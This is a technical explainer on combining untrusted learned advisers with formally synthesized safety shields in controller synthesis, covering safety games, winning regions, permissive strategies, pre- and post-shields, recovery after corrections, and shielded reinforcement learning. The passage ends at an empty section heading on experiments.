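# Combining hard safety requirements with external advice in controller synthesis

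## The controller, the adviser and the two kinds of requirement

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that steers a system so that its behaviour meets a stated specification. The system and its surroundings together form the plant, for example a water tank with its valve and users, or a building with its heating and the weather outside. Engineers usually require that certain events, such as an overflow or a collision, never happen, and that the plant otherwise does its job well. Logical methods can prove that a collision never happens, but they struggle with large systems and mostly disregard how well the plant performs. Neural networks trained by trial and error often perform very well, but they come with no proof of how they will behave.

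One way to have both is to use the network as an adviser to a separately built controller, which makes the final decision. At each time step, the adviser, an external policy without any guarantee, proposes an action based on the plant's current state. The controller checks the proposal against the requirement and issues either that action or a different one, and the plant moves to a new state. Because the adviser can affect the plant only through the controller, a proof about the controller covers the whole system, however bad the proposals are. The proof applies to the real plant only to the extent that the plant model it relies on is accurate.

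### Plants, policies and rewards

The usual model of a plant is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a transition function p, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) uses a taxi on a square grid as its example. A state lists the positions of the taxi and all waiting passengers, and the actions are up, right, down and left. The taxi moves exactly as commanded, but each passenger it collects reappears at a random place. Even a ten-by-ten grid with three passengers has up to 100⁴, or 100 million, states.

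A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on the history of states so far. Many policies, such as "drive towards the nearest passenger", use only the current state. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the plant and the policy can produce together. Because passengers reappear at random, a single policy has many runs.

Comparing policies requires a single number for each infinite stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … The discounted reward is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a passenger with reward 1 counts as 1 if the taxi collects him now and about 0.35 if it collects him ten steps later. The mean payoff is the long-run average reward per step. A taxi that collects one such passenger every eight steps forever has a mean payoff of 1/8, even if it collected nobody in its first thousand steps. Reinforcement learning,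 the trial-and-error method used to train most advisers, looks for a policy with the highest expected reward, commonly discounted.

### Why a large penalty is not a hard requirement

A hard requirement is a property that every possible run must satisfy, even if performance suffers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues count a run as possible if each of its transitions has a probability above zero. A soft objective is a quantity, such as the discounted reward, that the controller should maximize or minimize while meeting the hard requirement.

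Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever something forbidden happens is not equivalent to imposing a hard requirement, because maximising expected reward still favours a violation whenever its probability times the penalty is below the gain. Suppose a shortcut earns a taxi 5 extra units of reward and ends in a collision once in 1,000 trips. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the shortcut gains 4 on average and the policy with the highest expected reward takes it. A penalty of 10,000 raises the expected loss to 10 and rules this shortcut out. The same penalty still allows a second shortcut with the same gain and a collision risk of one in 10,000, where the expected loss is again 1, whereas a hard requirement excludes both shortcuts.

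Trained policies do make this trade. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone on a grid where wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course, and deducted reward for safety violations. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent on a slippery grid with lava settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. Some of those violations may be due to exploration, since a learner has to try actions to find out what they do.

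In principle, a large enough penalty for failure can make a controller safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a deterministic plant, assuming an upper limit on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and is also the best among the safe policies. However, the required penalty depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics, and a designer often cannot compute it. It also grows exponentially with the delay before failure. At γ = 0.9, a penalty incurred fifty steps later is multiplied by about 0.005, so it would have to be about 200 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, while training produces approximations to them.

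Randomness raises the threshold further. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states in which each step has a reward of −1 and the unsafe end is closer than the safe one. Walking into the unsafe end is optimal if the penalty for doing so is 1, but going to the safe end is optimal once the penalty exceeds 2. If the last step towards the safe end can fail, the agent may have to retry it many times. The penalty must then grow with the expected number of retries, or ending unsafely will give a higher expected total reward than continuing to retry. Even with a large enough penalty, "safe" in the paper's theorem means the lowest achievable probability of failure, which can be above zero.

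*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a building's heating controller, one with the comfort band as a constraint and one with a weighted penalty for leaving it. The two versions agree once the weight exceeds the shadow price, the marginal cost of meeting the requirement. A weight chosen on 30 training scenarios matched the constraint there to within 0.2 per cent. On 48 unseen buildings the same weight gave a score 3.9 per cent worse, and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with building and climate. The constraint in this study is weaker than a hard requirement, since it applies to a model's prediction for the next five minutes and is relaxed when no action can meet it. When the score gave comfort very little value, the penalised version did up to 28 per cent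 better, so a penalty is the right tool when comfort is a real preference.

The weight needed also depends on the shape of the penalty. Chen and colleagues use a penalty proportional to the violation, at least in the model-based controller, so a finite weight can give exact agreement. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, points out that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, typically require the weight to go to infinity for exact agreement.

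Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed weights however well they are tuned. A weight sets only the rate at which a requirement is traded against other objectives, whereas a constraint sets a level that anyone can check. A designer who lowers a weight has relaxed the requirement, but the change can look like routine adjustment. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, which are the kind at issue here.

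### Safety, liveness and a language for both

How a controller can enforce a hard requirement depends on whether a finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. A safety specification requires that something never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a specification for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once a tank has overflowed, no later behaviour can satisfy the requirement "the tank never overflows".

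A liveness requirement demands that something eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite run can violate it, because every finite sequence has some infinite continuation that satisfies it (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*). A ten-hour test flight without an arrival therefore doesn't violate the requirement. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety requirement. If the drone must reach its destination within 30 minutes, an observer can see after 30 minutes that it has failed. Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed in *Defining Liveness* that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the destination without ever colliding" splits into "never collide" and "eventually arrive".

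Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such requirements. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, evaluated from its first step. The statement "open" is true if the valve is open at that step. The operator X ("next") moves a statement one step later, so "X open" is true if the valve is open at the second step. G ("always") requires a statement to hold at every step, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at some step.

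Alshiekh and colleagues apply these operators to a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to spare the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The formula for closing the valve means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it is also closed at the two steps after that. A second formula sets the same rule for opening, and G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require the water level to stay above 0 and below 100. All four are safety specifications. The operators can also be combined. For example, "G F collected" means that at every moment the taxi will still collect a passenger at some later point, so it keeps finding passengers forever. This is a liveness requirement.

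### What synthesis leaves open

Reactive synthesis takes such a formula and a model of how the plant can respond to actions. It returns a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the plant does, or reports that none exists. For a safety specification, the algorithm treats the plant as an opponent in a game and computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever.

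The formula only divides runs into permitted and forbidden ones. Suppose a taxi must visit a petrol station every t steps. A taxi that circles the station forever meets this requirement, even if it never picks anyone up. Pure synthesis may return a controller that does this or one that serves many passengers, since both satisfy the specification. Quantitative forms of synthesis also optimise a numerical measure of performance. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, these methods scale far worse than reinforcement learning with neural networks, and because they maximise worst-case performance, trained controllers outperform them on average.

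The designer cannot always write down the soft objective either. In the water tank example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows how. A car passenger may want to travel both quickly and smoothly, but be unable to express the balance as a formula. In other cases the objective is clear, but the model is too large to optimise over. Often a good policy already exists, and someone wants to add a requirement that its training did not include. For example, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained their taxi network only to collect passengers, on a grid that did not yet have the petrol station or the obstacles. In such cases the designer has a policy that embodies the objective, and the policy's proposals are the most convenient way to access that objective.

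### Forms of advice

The simplest advice is a single action per step. If that action is unsafe, the advice doesn't help the controller choose a replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the adviser rank some or all of the actions. The controller executes the first safe action on the list and chooses for itself only if every listed action is unsafe.

Many trained policies output a probability distribution over actions. For example, the heating policy that Chen and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning outputs a bell curve over airflow and reheating for each zone. The distribution shows how strongly the policy favours an action, which is not quite the same as how good the action is.

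Action values come closer to that. The value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the plant is in state s, the controller takes action a, and the best policy takes over from there. Suppose three actions have the values 10, 9.9 and 2. A ranking would give only their order, but the values also show that ruling out the top action lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, while ruling out the top two lowers it by 8. The best policy here is chosen without the hard requirement, so the values are too high if the controller has to overrule the adviser again later. The values are also only estimates when they come from a neural network.

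The most informative form is a readable model of the adviser. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran their network on the plant for many steps, recorded each state and the action chosen there, and fitted a decision tree, or several trees that vote, to the records. Such a tree is small enough for a synthesis algorithm to evaluate in every state before the controller runs, and the finished controller no longer needs the network. However, the tree only approximates the network, so the controller will sometimes follow advice that the network would not have given.

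Earlier work also placed a check between a sophisticated component and the world. Runtime enforcement monitors the events a program emits and stops the program or alters an event before a violation occurs. Runtime assurance, which engineers have applied to robots and drones, pairs a high-performance controller with a verified one and switches to the verified one when safety is at risk. Könighofer and colleagues also relate shields to supervisory control theory. A shield lets only safe actions reach the plant, and in supervisory control theory a high-level controller disables certain actions of the controllers beneath it.

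## Finding the actions that keep safety possible

### Why checking the next state fails

A controller that filters advice has to determine which actions are safe. If the plant cannot stop at once, checking only whether an action violates the specification at the next step is not enough, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while everything still looks normal.

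The failure appears in a small model where a car moves along a row of cells at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller first changes the speed by at most 1, and then the car moves. Suppose the speed is 3 and five free cells lie between the car and the edge. Holding the speed leaves two free cells, so the simple rule permits it. But the car can no longer stop in time. Even with full braking, it uses up both free cells in the next step and falls off the edge in the step after that.

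The controller must avoid any action that leads to a state from which it cannot stay safe forever. Finding those states requires looking arbitrarily far ahead and allowing for everything the plant might do. Modelling the problem as a safety game reduces this to a finite computation.

### Building the game

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata, finite machines that change state as they read a run step by step. At each step, both read the same observation and action. An observation is the information about the plant that matters for safety, such as the water level in a tank.

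The safety automaton tracks the specification with a set of safe states, and a run satisfies the specification if the automaton never leaves them. Every safety specification in linear temporal logic has such an automaton. For example, a rule might require each valve setting to last at least three seconds. The automaton's states must then record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds, or three or more. This gives six safe states, plus an error state for a valve that switches too early.

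The other automaton is the abstraction, a simplified model of the plant that tracks what the plant can do next. If the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the level one second later is between 50 and 52 litres, because 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out. Any other level sends the abstraction to its own error state. The abstraction has no probabilities, so it treats rare observations the same as common ones.

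A state of the game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In each turn the environment picks an observation l, the controller sees it and picks an action a, and both automata read the pair (l, a). The game then moves from its current state g to a new state, written δ(g, l, a). The controller loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state while the abstraction still holds. If the abstraction fails, the controller wins. Without this last rule, the environment could always win by making the tank jump from half full straight to overflowing.

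### Computing the winning region

The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all game states in which the controller has not lost. It then repeats one deletion step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g in Wᵢ : for every observation l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ }.

The step deletes a state if some observation leaves the controller no action that keeps the system in the current set. The algorithm stops once a step deletes nothing, and the remaining set W is the winning region.

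In the car example, the first step deletes the states in which every action sends the car over the edge: speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with at most one. The second step deletes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to a deleted state and holding the speed sends the car over the edge. The third step deletes nothing. A car therefore needs at least three free cells at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2. At speed 3 with five free cells, braking is the only safe action.

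The algorithm must stop, because the game has finitely many states and every step but the last removes at least one. In the worst case it needs as many steps as there are states. If each step goes through all possible moves again, the running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to avoid this repetition. For each situation where the controller must act, the algorithm keeps count of the moves that still lead into the current set. Deleting a state lowers the counts for the situations that lead to it, and when a count reaches zero, the controller has no safe action left there. The algorithm handles each move at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of moves alone.

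The same computation solves a reachability game, in which the environment tries to force a visit to a target. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on games, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for these games the most fundamental result in the book.

This takes little computation relative to the size of the game, but the game can be very large. A plant with ten independent parts of ten states each has ten billion states. Finkbeiner, Metzger and Nayak (2025) note in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* that combining a complete plant model with the specification can make synthesis computationally infeasible. They instead compute a controller from the specification alone and label each of its moves with a prediction about the plant. The move is safe if the prediction holds. They then adapt the controller to a particular plant by checking these predictions.

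Alshiekh and colleagues keep the game small by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. In the video game Seaquest, their learner uses images of the screen to steer a submarine. The specification covers only when the submarine must surface and when it must not, so the shield needs just the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board.

The deletion may never end if there are infinitely many states. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) applies the same iteration to games described by logical formulas, without a guarantee that it terminates.

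### Why the result is exactly right

The last step deleted nothing from W, so for every state in W and every observation, some action leads back into W. A controller that always picks such an action never leaves W, and it stays safe because W contains no state in which it has lost.

W is also the largest set with this property. Let X be any set of states in which the controller has not lost, and suppose that for every state in X and every observation, some action leads back into X. X starts inside W₀. If X lies inside Wᵢ, those actions also lead into Wᵢ, so the deletion step keeps every state in X, and X lies inside Wᵢ₊₁. By induction, the algorithm never deletes a state in X, so X lies inside W.

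The environment can force a violation from every state the algorithm deletes. If the algorithm deleted a state in step i, there is an observation after which every action leads to a state that was deleted earlier or was never in W₀. By picking such an observation each turn, the environment keeps lowering the step number and forces a violation within i turns. For example, the car with two free cells at speed 3 was deleted in the second step, and it falls after two moves.

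### The water tank by hand

The 100-litre tank from the previous section illustrates the rules that this computation produces. The permitted levels are 1 to 99, in whole litres. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second when it is closed.

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case nobody draws water and the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. From 93 litres it reaches at most 99, which is permitted. From 94 it could reach 100, so the controller must not open the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits it to three seconds without inflow, during which the level can fall by 3 × 1 = 3 litres. From 4 litres it falls to 1 at worst, so the controller must not close the valve below 4.

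A valve that has already kept its setting for three seconds can change again after any further second, so keeping the setting is less risky than switching to it. The same arithmetic gives all four limits:

| Valve so far | Open for the next second | Closed for the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Open for three seconds or more | safe up to 97 litres | safe from 4 litres |
| Closed for three seconds or more | safe up to 93 litres | safe from 2 litres |

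When the level is 1 litre and the valve is closed, opening the valve is the only safe action. The valve must then stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the inflow is at its minimum of 1 litre a second and the users draw the same amount, the level doesn't rise and the valve stays open indefinitely. Between 4 and 93 litres, both settings are safe whenever the valve is free to change.

Alshiekh and colleagues obtained the limits of 93 and 4 litres automatically. Their game has 602 states after merging all lost states into one and all states with a failed abstraction into another. Most of the 602 are winning, and computing the shield took less than a second. In a slightly different encoding, counted by hand, six valve histories at 99 levels make 594 combinations, of which the algorithm deletes only nine. It deletes six in the first step, such as 98 litres with one more second of compulsory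 inflow, and three in the second, such as 96 litres with two more seconds.

The rules are cautious. If the controller closed the valve at 3 litres, the tank would run dry only if the users drew a full litre in each of the next three seconds. They may well draw less, but the abstraction allows them to draw that much, so the controller must not close the valve at that level.

### The most permissive strategy

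A strategy normally gives the controller one action for each situation, but it can also give a set of actions and leave the choice open. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) compares such strategies by the runs they allow. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows all of the other's runs and some more. A winning strategy is most permissive if it allows every run that any winning strategy allows.

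In a safety game, a most permissive strategy exists from every state in the winning region, and it is simple to describe. In state g, after observation l, it permits

{ a : δ(g, l, a) is in W },

that is, any action that stays in the winning region.

The proof uses only the facts about W above. The "stay in W" strategy wins because it always permits at least one action and keeps the game in W. If another strategy ever permitted an action that leads outside W, the environment could then force a violation, so that strategy would not be winning. Every winning strategy therefore chooses only among the actions that "stay in W" permits. Any two most permissive strategies allow all of each other's runs, so they allow exactly the same runs.

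The strategy also needs no memory beyond the current game state, which contains any relevant history, such as the time since the valve last switched. Cano Córdoba (2025) cites this as a classical result in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* and states that the computation needed to find the strategy is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

The controller can compute W once, without any information about the adviser, and then check each proposed action by looking up a single game state. A pre-shield gives the adviser a list of safe actions, and a post-shield checks the action the adviser has chosen. The adviser can be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, and it can change from one step to the next. Any sequence of safe actions is safe, so the check doesn't depend on what the adviser will do later. If the adviser's policy already wins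 the game on its own, the controller never overrules it.

A controller that has only one winning strategy lacks this freedom. Suppose synthesis returns the rule "open the valve at 20 litres and close it at 80", but the adviser recommends closing it at 60 because heating a fuller tank would use more energy. The winning region shows that closing at 60 is safe, but the controller cannot determine this from its rule alone.

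Bernet and colleagues mention two further advantages of permissive strategies. If a temporary fault blocks one action, the controller may be able to take another instead of waiting, and an engineer who refines the controller later has more behaviours to choose from. They also prove that a most permissive strategy exists only for games that are essentially safety games, so liveness requirements need different treatment.

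### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers the real plant only if the abstraction allows everything the plant can do. Engineers can obtain such an abstraction in several ways, but in every case no run of the plant may take it to its error state.

An abstraction that allows more behaviours than the real system has is safe but restrictive. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, three seconds add at most 4.5 litres, and the controller could safely open the valve at 94 litres. It would not open it, however, because its model allows an inflow of up to 2 litres a second.

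If the abstraction excludes behaviour that the plant can show, safety is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a new pump delivers 3 litres a second. The controller still opens the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level may have reached 102. The rule that the controller wins when the abstraction fails makes this worse. Once the level has risen by 3 litres in one second, the game counts as won and every later action counts as safe, so the controller stops filtering actions just when the plant has behaved unexpectedly. However, such an observation also proves that the model is wrong, so the controller could use it to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

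Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, given the abstraction, the shield disables no more actions than necessary. For every disabled action, they construct a plant that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that plant, taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards. The real plant may be safer, but the abstraction and the observations so far do not rule out the constructed one.

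The game also assumes that the controller receives the current observation before it acts. Cano Córdoba treats the case in which observations arrive late. The controller may then take only actions that are safe in every state the plant may have reached in the meantime. If the tank's level reading is one second old, a closed valve has to open at a reading of 2 litres instead of 1, because the true level may already be 1. The controller should also store its recent actions, which narrow down the possible states. This makes the game larger, because each state now comes with a list of recent actions, and the number of such lists grows exponentially with the delay.

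### When no controller exists

The algorithm may delete the plant's initial state, or even every state. The specification is then unrealisable, meaning no controller can guarantee it against everything the abstraction allows, even with more computing time or a better adviser.

A long enough holding time makes the water tank unrealisable. If each valve setting had to last 49 seconds instead of three, a controller would still exist, because opening the valve at 1 litre would add at most 98 litres and bring the level to 99. With 50 seconds, the level could reach 101. Whenever the valve is closed, the environment can drain the tank until the controller has to open the valve, and then fill the tank until it overflows. If the valve starts open, the environment can first fill the tank until the controller has to close the valve, so the winning region is empty.

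The designer then has to change one of the inputs. In this example, a shorter holding time or a larger tank would be enough. In other cases the abstraction is too coarse, and a more precise model of the same plant makes the specification realisable.

Synthesis can also restrict the environment. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) gives algorithms that compute assumptions under which a controller exists, while ruling out as little of the environment's behaviour as possible. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) addresses environments that include people. In its example, a person and a robot assemble products from shared parts and must never work on the same part at once. The robot can avoid parts the person is holding, but it cannot stop the person from reaching for a part the robot is holding,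 so it has no winning strategy.

Their algorithm looks for the mildest set of prohibitions on the person that lets the robot win, measured by the worst-case long-run average of restrictions. Here the person only has to avoid reaching for a part the robot is holding. Assigning fixed parts to each of them would also work, but it would restrict the person much more. Similarly, a pedestrian only has to avoid crossing the street when a car is close. The robot's guarantee depends on people following the guidelines. If someone ignores one, the method supplies a substitute set for the new situation, if one exists.

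## Shields: passing on safe advice and replacing unsafe advice

A controller can use the winning region to check whether a proposed action is safe, but it also needs a rule for handling the proposal. A shield applies such a rule by restricting or replacing the adviser's actions so that the plant executes only safe ones.

### One step with a shield

Let g be the current state of the safety game, l the latest observation, and W the winning region. As before, δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows action a. A pre-shield gives the adviser the list of actions that the most permissive strategy permits:

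Pre(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }.

The adviser chooses from this list, and the plant executes the choice. A post-shield acts after the adviser has proposed an action a, and it returns a single action:

Post(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) is in W, and a′ otherwise.

Here a′ is a safe action the designer chose in advance for this case. Both kinds of shield then move to the game state that follows the executed action, so a pre-shield also needs the adviser's chosen action as input.

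Suppose the car from the previous section has speed 2 and five free cells between it and the edge. Accelerating would leave it at speed 3 with two free cells, which is too few to stop. Holding the speed is safe and leaves three free cells, and braking is safe and leaves four. A pre-shield therefore lets the adviser choose only between "hold" and "brake". A post-shield acts after the adviser proposes an action. It passes on "hold" unchanged but replaces "accelerate" with a safe action, such as "brake".

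In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, so it may brake even though holding the speed would be closer to the proposal. A ranking from the adviser reduces this problem, because the shield then executes the first safe action on the list. With the list "accelerate, hold, brake", the car holds its speed. If the list contains all actions, a post-shield executes the action the adviser would have picked from a pre-shield's list. If the adviser gives no ranking, the shield can pick the safe action most similar to the proposal, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest in their 2025 overview.

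The choice between the two positions often depends on the adviser. A post-shield works with any finished policy, because the policy needs no input from the shield. A pre-shield needs an adviser that can accept a list of allowed actions. Several common learning algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation, have "masked" versions that take the set of forbidden actions as an extra input.

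In *Shield synthesis*, Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) use a pre-shield to give a human operator a list of safe actions to choose from when planning missions for unmanned aircraft. Since a specification can have thousands of states, the operator may not see why an action is missing from the list. The shield therefore looks for a minimal set of rules and signals that is enough to make the action unsafe. It then shows the operator how that action could lead to a violation, if possible as a single sequence of events.

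### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the shield always has an action to issue, and no run violates the specification as long as the plant behaves as the abstraction allows.

While the game is in the winning region W, at least one safe action is available after every observation, so the pre-shield's list is never empty and the post-shield always has a replacement. The executed action keeps the game in W, whatever the adviser proposed.

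The second property is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks only actions after which the environment could force a violation within some number i of turns. The proof constructs a plant in which such a violation can happen. At each step, this plant picks the next observation uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows. If the abstraction never allows more than m observations, each has a probability of at least 1/m. Whatever the adviser does next, there is therefore a probability of at least (1/m)ⁱ that the plant makes the moves that force a violation.

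In the water tank, for example, the shield blocks the opening of a closed valve at 94 litres. If the valve were opened, the level in the constructed plant would rise by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second with equal probability. The tank would overflow if the level rose by 2 litres in all three compulsory seconds, which has a probability of (1/3)³, or about 4 per cent.

"Minimal" here means that the shield blocks an action only if some plant consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. This condition applies to each step separately, so the shield may still override the adviser more often than necessary over a whole run. Suppose a taxi can safely turn left or right. The adviser proposes left, into a lane where the shield will have to override the next ten proposals, while on the right it would not have to override any. A minimally interfering shield still lets the taxi turn left,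 because the turn itself is safe. Maximising agreement with the adviser over the whole run is a separate optimisation problem.

The proof also places no condition on the replacement except that it must be safe, so two shields that block the same actions can perform very differently.

### What safety costs and what a poor replacement costs

The choice of replacement action can greatly affect the reward. For example, a vehicle that has to cross a river can take an unsafe bridge for a reward of 10, take a safe detour for 8, or wait for 0. The adviser is a fixed policy that always proposes the bridge. The shield blocks the bridge and has to choose between the two safe actions without information about their rewards. If it substitutes waiting, the reward is 0 instead of the 8 available from the detour.

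The total loss of 10 has two parts. The safety requirement accounts for 2, because even the best safe controller achieves only 8. No choice of replacement can recover this part, although a more precise abstraction might if the bridge is in fact safe. The other 8 are lost because the adviser ignores the shield. It proposes an action that the shield will never execute, and this proposal contains no information about the next-best option.

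If the adviser instead submits the ranking "bridge, detour", the shield executes the detour and recovers the 8. A pre-shield achieves the same if the adviser can compare the two actions on the list. Counting overrides would not help, because replacing the bridge with either the detour or waiting is one override.

### Handing control back after a correction

The first shields were designed for hardware, where the adviser is a circuit or program that is usually correct. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) consider designs that are too complex to verify or whose source code is unavailable. They attach a shield that enforces a few critical rules and leaves everything else to the design. The shield must correct a wrong output in the same time step, without stopping the system or waiting for more information.

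Their example is a traffic light controller at a crossing. Two of its rules are that both roads must never have a green light at the same time, and that green must not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both are red. The 2017 article by Könighofer and colleagues compares two shields for these rules:

| Step | Controller's output | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both red | both red | both red |
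| 2 | both green | second road green | both red |
| 3 | first road green | both red | first road green |
| 4 | first road green | first road green | first road green |
| 5 | both red | both red | both red |

Both shields have to correct step 2, and both corrections are safe. But shield A has now given the second road a green light, so it has to deviate from the controller again at step 3, while shield B can return control immediately.

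The problem arises because a hardware design may continue as if its output had taken effect. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides when components may start a transfer on a shared data line. They inserted a counting error that made the arbiter start a transfer too early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter kept counting as if the transfer were under way, and the next transfer could begin only after that count finished. An adviser that reads the plant's current state at every step recovers more easily because its next proposal takes the correction into account. An adviser that follows a stored plan can lose track of the plant's actual state, as the arbiter did.

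After each wrong output, a k-stabilising shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, counting the step with the error. Since the shield cannot determine which correct output the design should have produced, it tracks all the possibilities and drops those that later outputs rule out. The synthesis algorithm finds the smallest possible k by solving a second game, in which the shield has to end its recovery phase again and again. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of states in the safety automaton. This is often acceptable because there are few critical rules and the computing time doesn't depend on the size of the design.

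In the 2015 version, the bound on deviations holds only if errors are far enough apart. If the design makes a second error during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits deviations from the design's outputs. The 2017 version can handle any number of errors, and the fail-safe mode is optional.

For some specifications, no bound k on the recovery time exists. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a case study on mission planning for unmanned aircraft, and introduces admissible shields, which give a weaker guarantee. Where the recovery time can be bounded, an admissible shield keeps to the smallest bound. Elsewhere, it picks the correction that would end the recovery soonest if the design's later outputs were favourable. If they are not, the shield may deviate from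 the design's outputs forever, but it still enforces the safety rules.

The 2017 article tests k-stabilising and admissible shields on nine sets of rules for the bus arbiter. Without a fail-safe mode, six sets had k-stabilising shields, with k between 2 and 5, and the other three had none. Admissible shields for those three took 66 to 786 seconds to compute and could recover within two to five steps under favourable conditions.

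The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues check each proposal separately. After an override, they return control as soon as the adviser proposes a safe action, but they do not guarantee recovery.

### Advisers that are still learning

An adviser that is still learning can adapt to the shield, but a post-shield makes the feedback ambiguous: when it overrides the learner's proposed action, the reward belongs to the action the plant executed instead. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner update its estimate for the executed action as usual, and they describe two options for the overridden proposal.

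When a shield replaces a learner's unsafe proposal during training, there are two ways to assign a reward to the proposal. One is to punish it with a negative reward, so the learner finds out that the action is unsafe without executing it. The other is to give it the reward that the executed action earned. The learner then treats the proposal as equivalent to its replacement and has no reason to avoid it. In both cases the shield must stay in place after training, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

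In the bridge example, suppose the shield replaces the bridge with waiting and the learner sometimes tries other actions. If the bridge proposal receives the reward of the executed action, its estimated value falls to 0. Once the learner has tried the detour and received 8, it proposes the detour from then on, recovering the 8 that the fixed adviser lost. If the shield instead substitutes the detour, both proposals have an estimated value of 8, and the learner may keep proposing the bridge, which does no harm while the shield is active. If the bridge proposal receives a punishment of −1, the learner moves to the detour whichever replacement the shield uses.

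In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the executed action. If the learner does this and makes no update for the action it proposed, its starting estimates matter. Suppose it learned a value of 10 for the bridge in earlier training without a shield. The shield now replaces every bridge proposal with waiting, so the learner updates only its estimate for waiting. The bridge keeps its value of 10, and the learner keeps proposing it, apart from occasional experiments. Punishing the proposal or assigning it the reward received for waiting would correct the estimate.

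Rankings also provide more feedback per step. If the learner ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for all three and for the replacement.

### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any finite MDP, given enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, these guarantees still hold when a shield is added. They treat the plant and the shield as one system whose states are pairs of a plant state and a shield state. This system is also an MDP, so the existing convergence theorems apply, and the learner converges to the best policy that uses only actions the shield permits.

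The combined system is an MDP only if the plant is one. The learner must also be able to observe the shield's state. In the water tank, the shield tracks how long the valve has held its setting. Suppose the learner sees only a level of 50 litres and an open valve, and proposes closing the valve. The shield accepts this if the valve has been open for three seconds and overrides it otherwise. The same proposal therefore appears to the learner to have different effects in the same situation. The learner doesn't need to observe the shield's state separately if the plant's state determines it. For example, a robot that must avoid certain cells on a grid only needs to know its own position.

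The replacement rule must also stay fixed. It may be random, but its probabilities can depend only on the current plant state, the shield's state and the submitted ranking. If the designer changes the rule during training, the learner faces a changing system and the proof no longer applies.

The theorem does not cover how long convergence takes. It also adds no guarantee if the learning algorithm had none before, as is generally the case for deep neural networks.

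### Experiments with shielded learning

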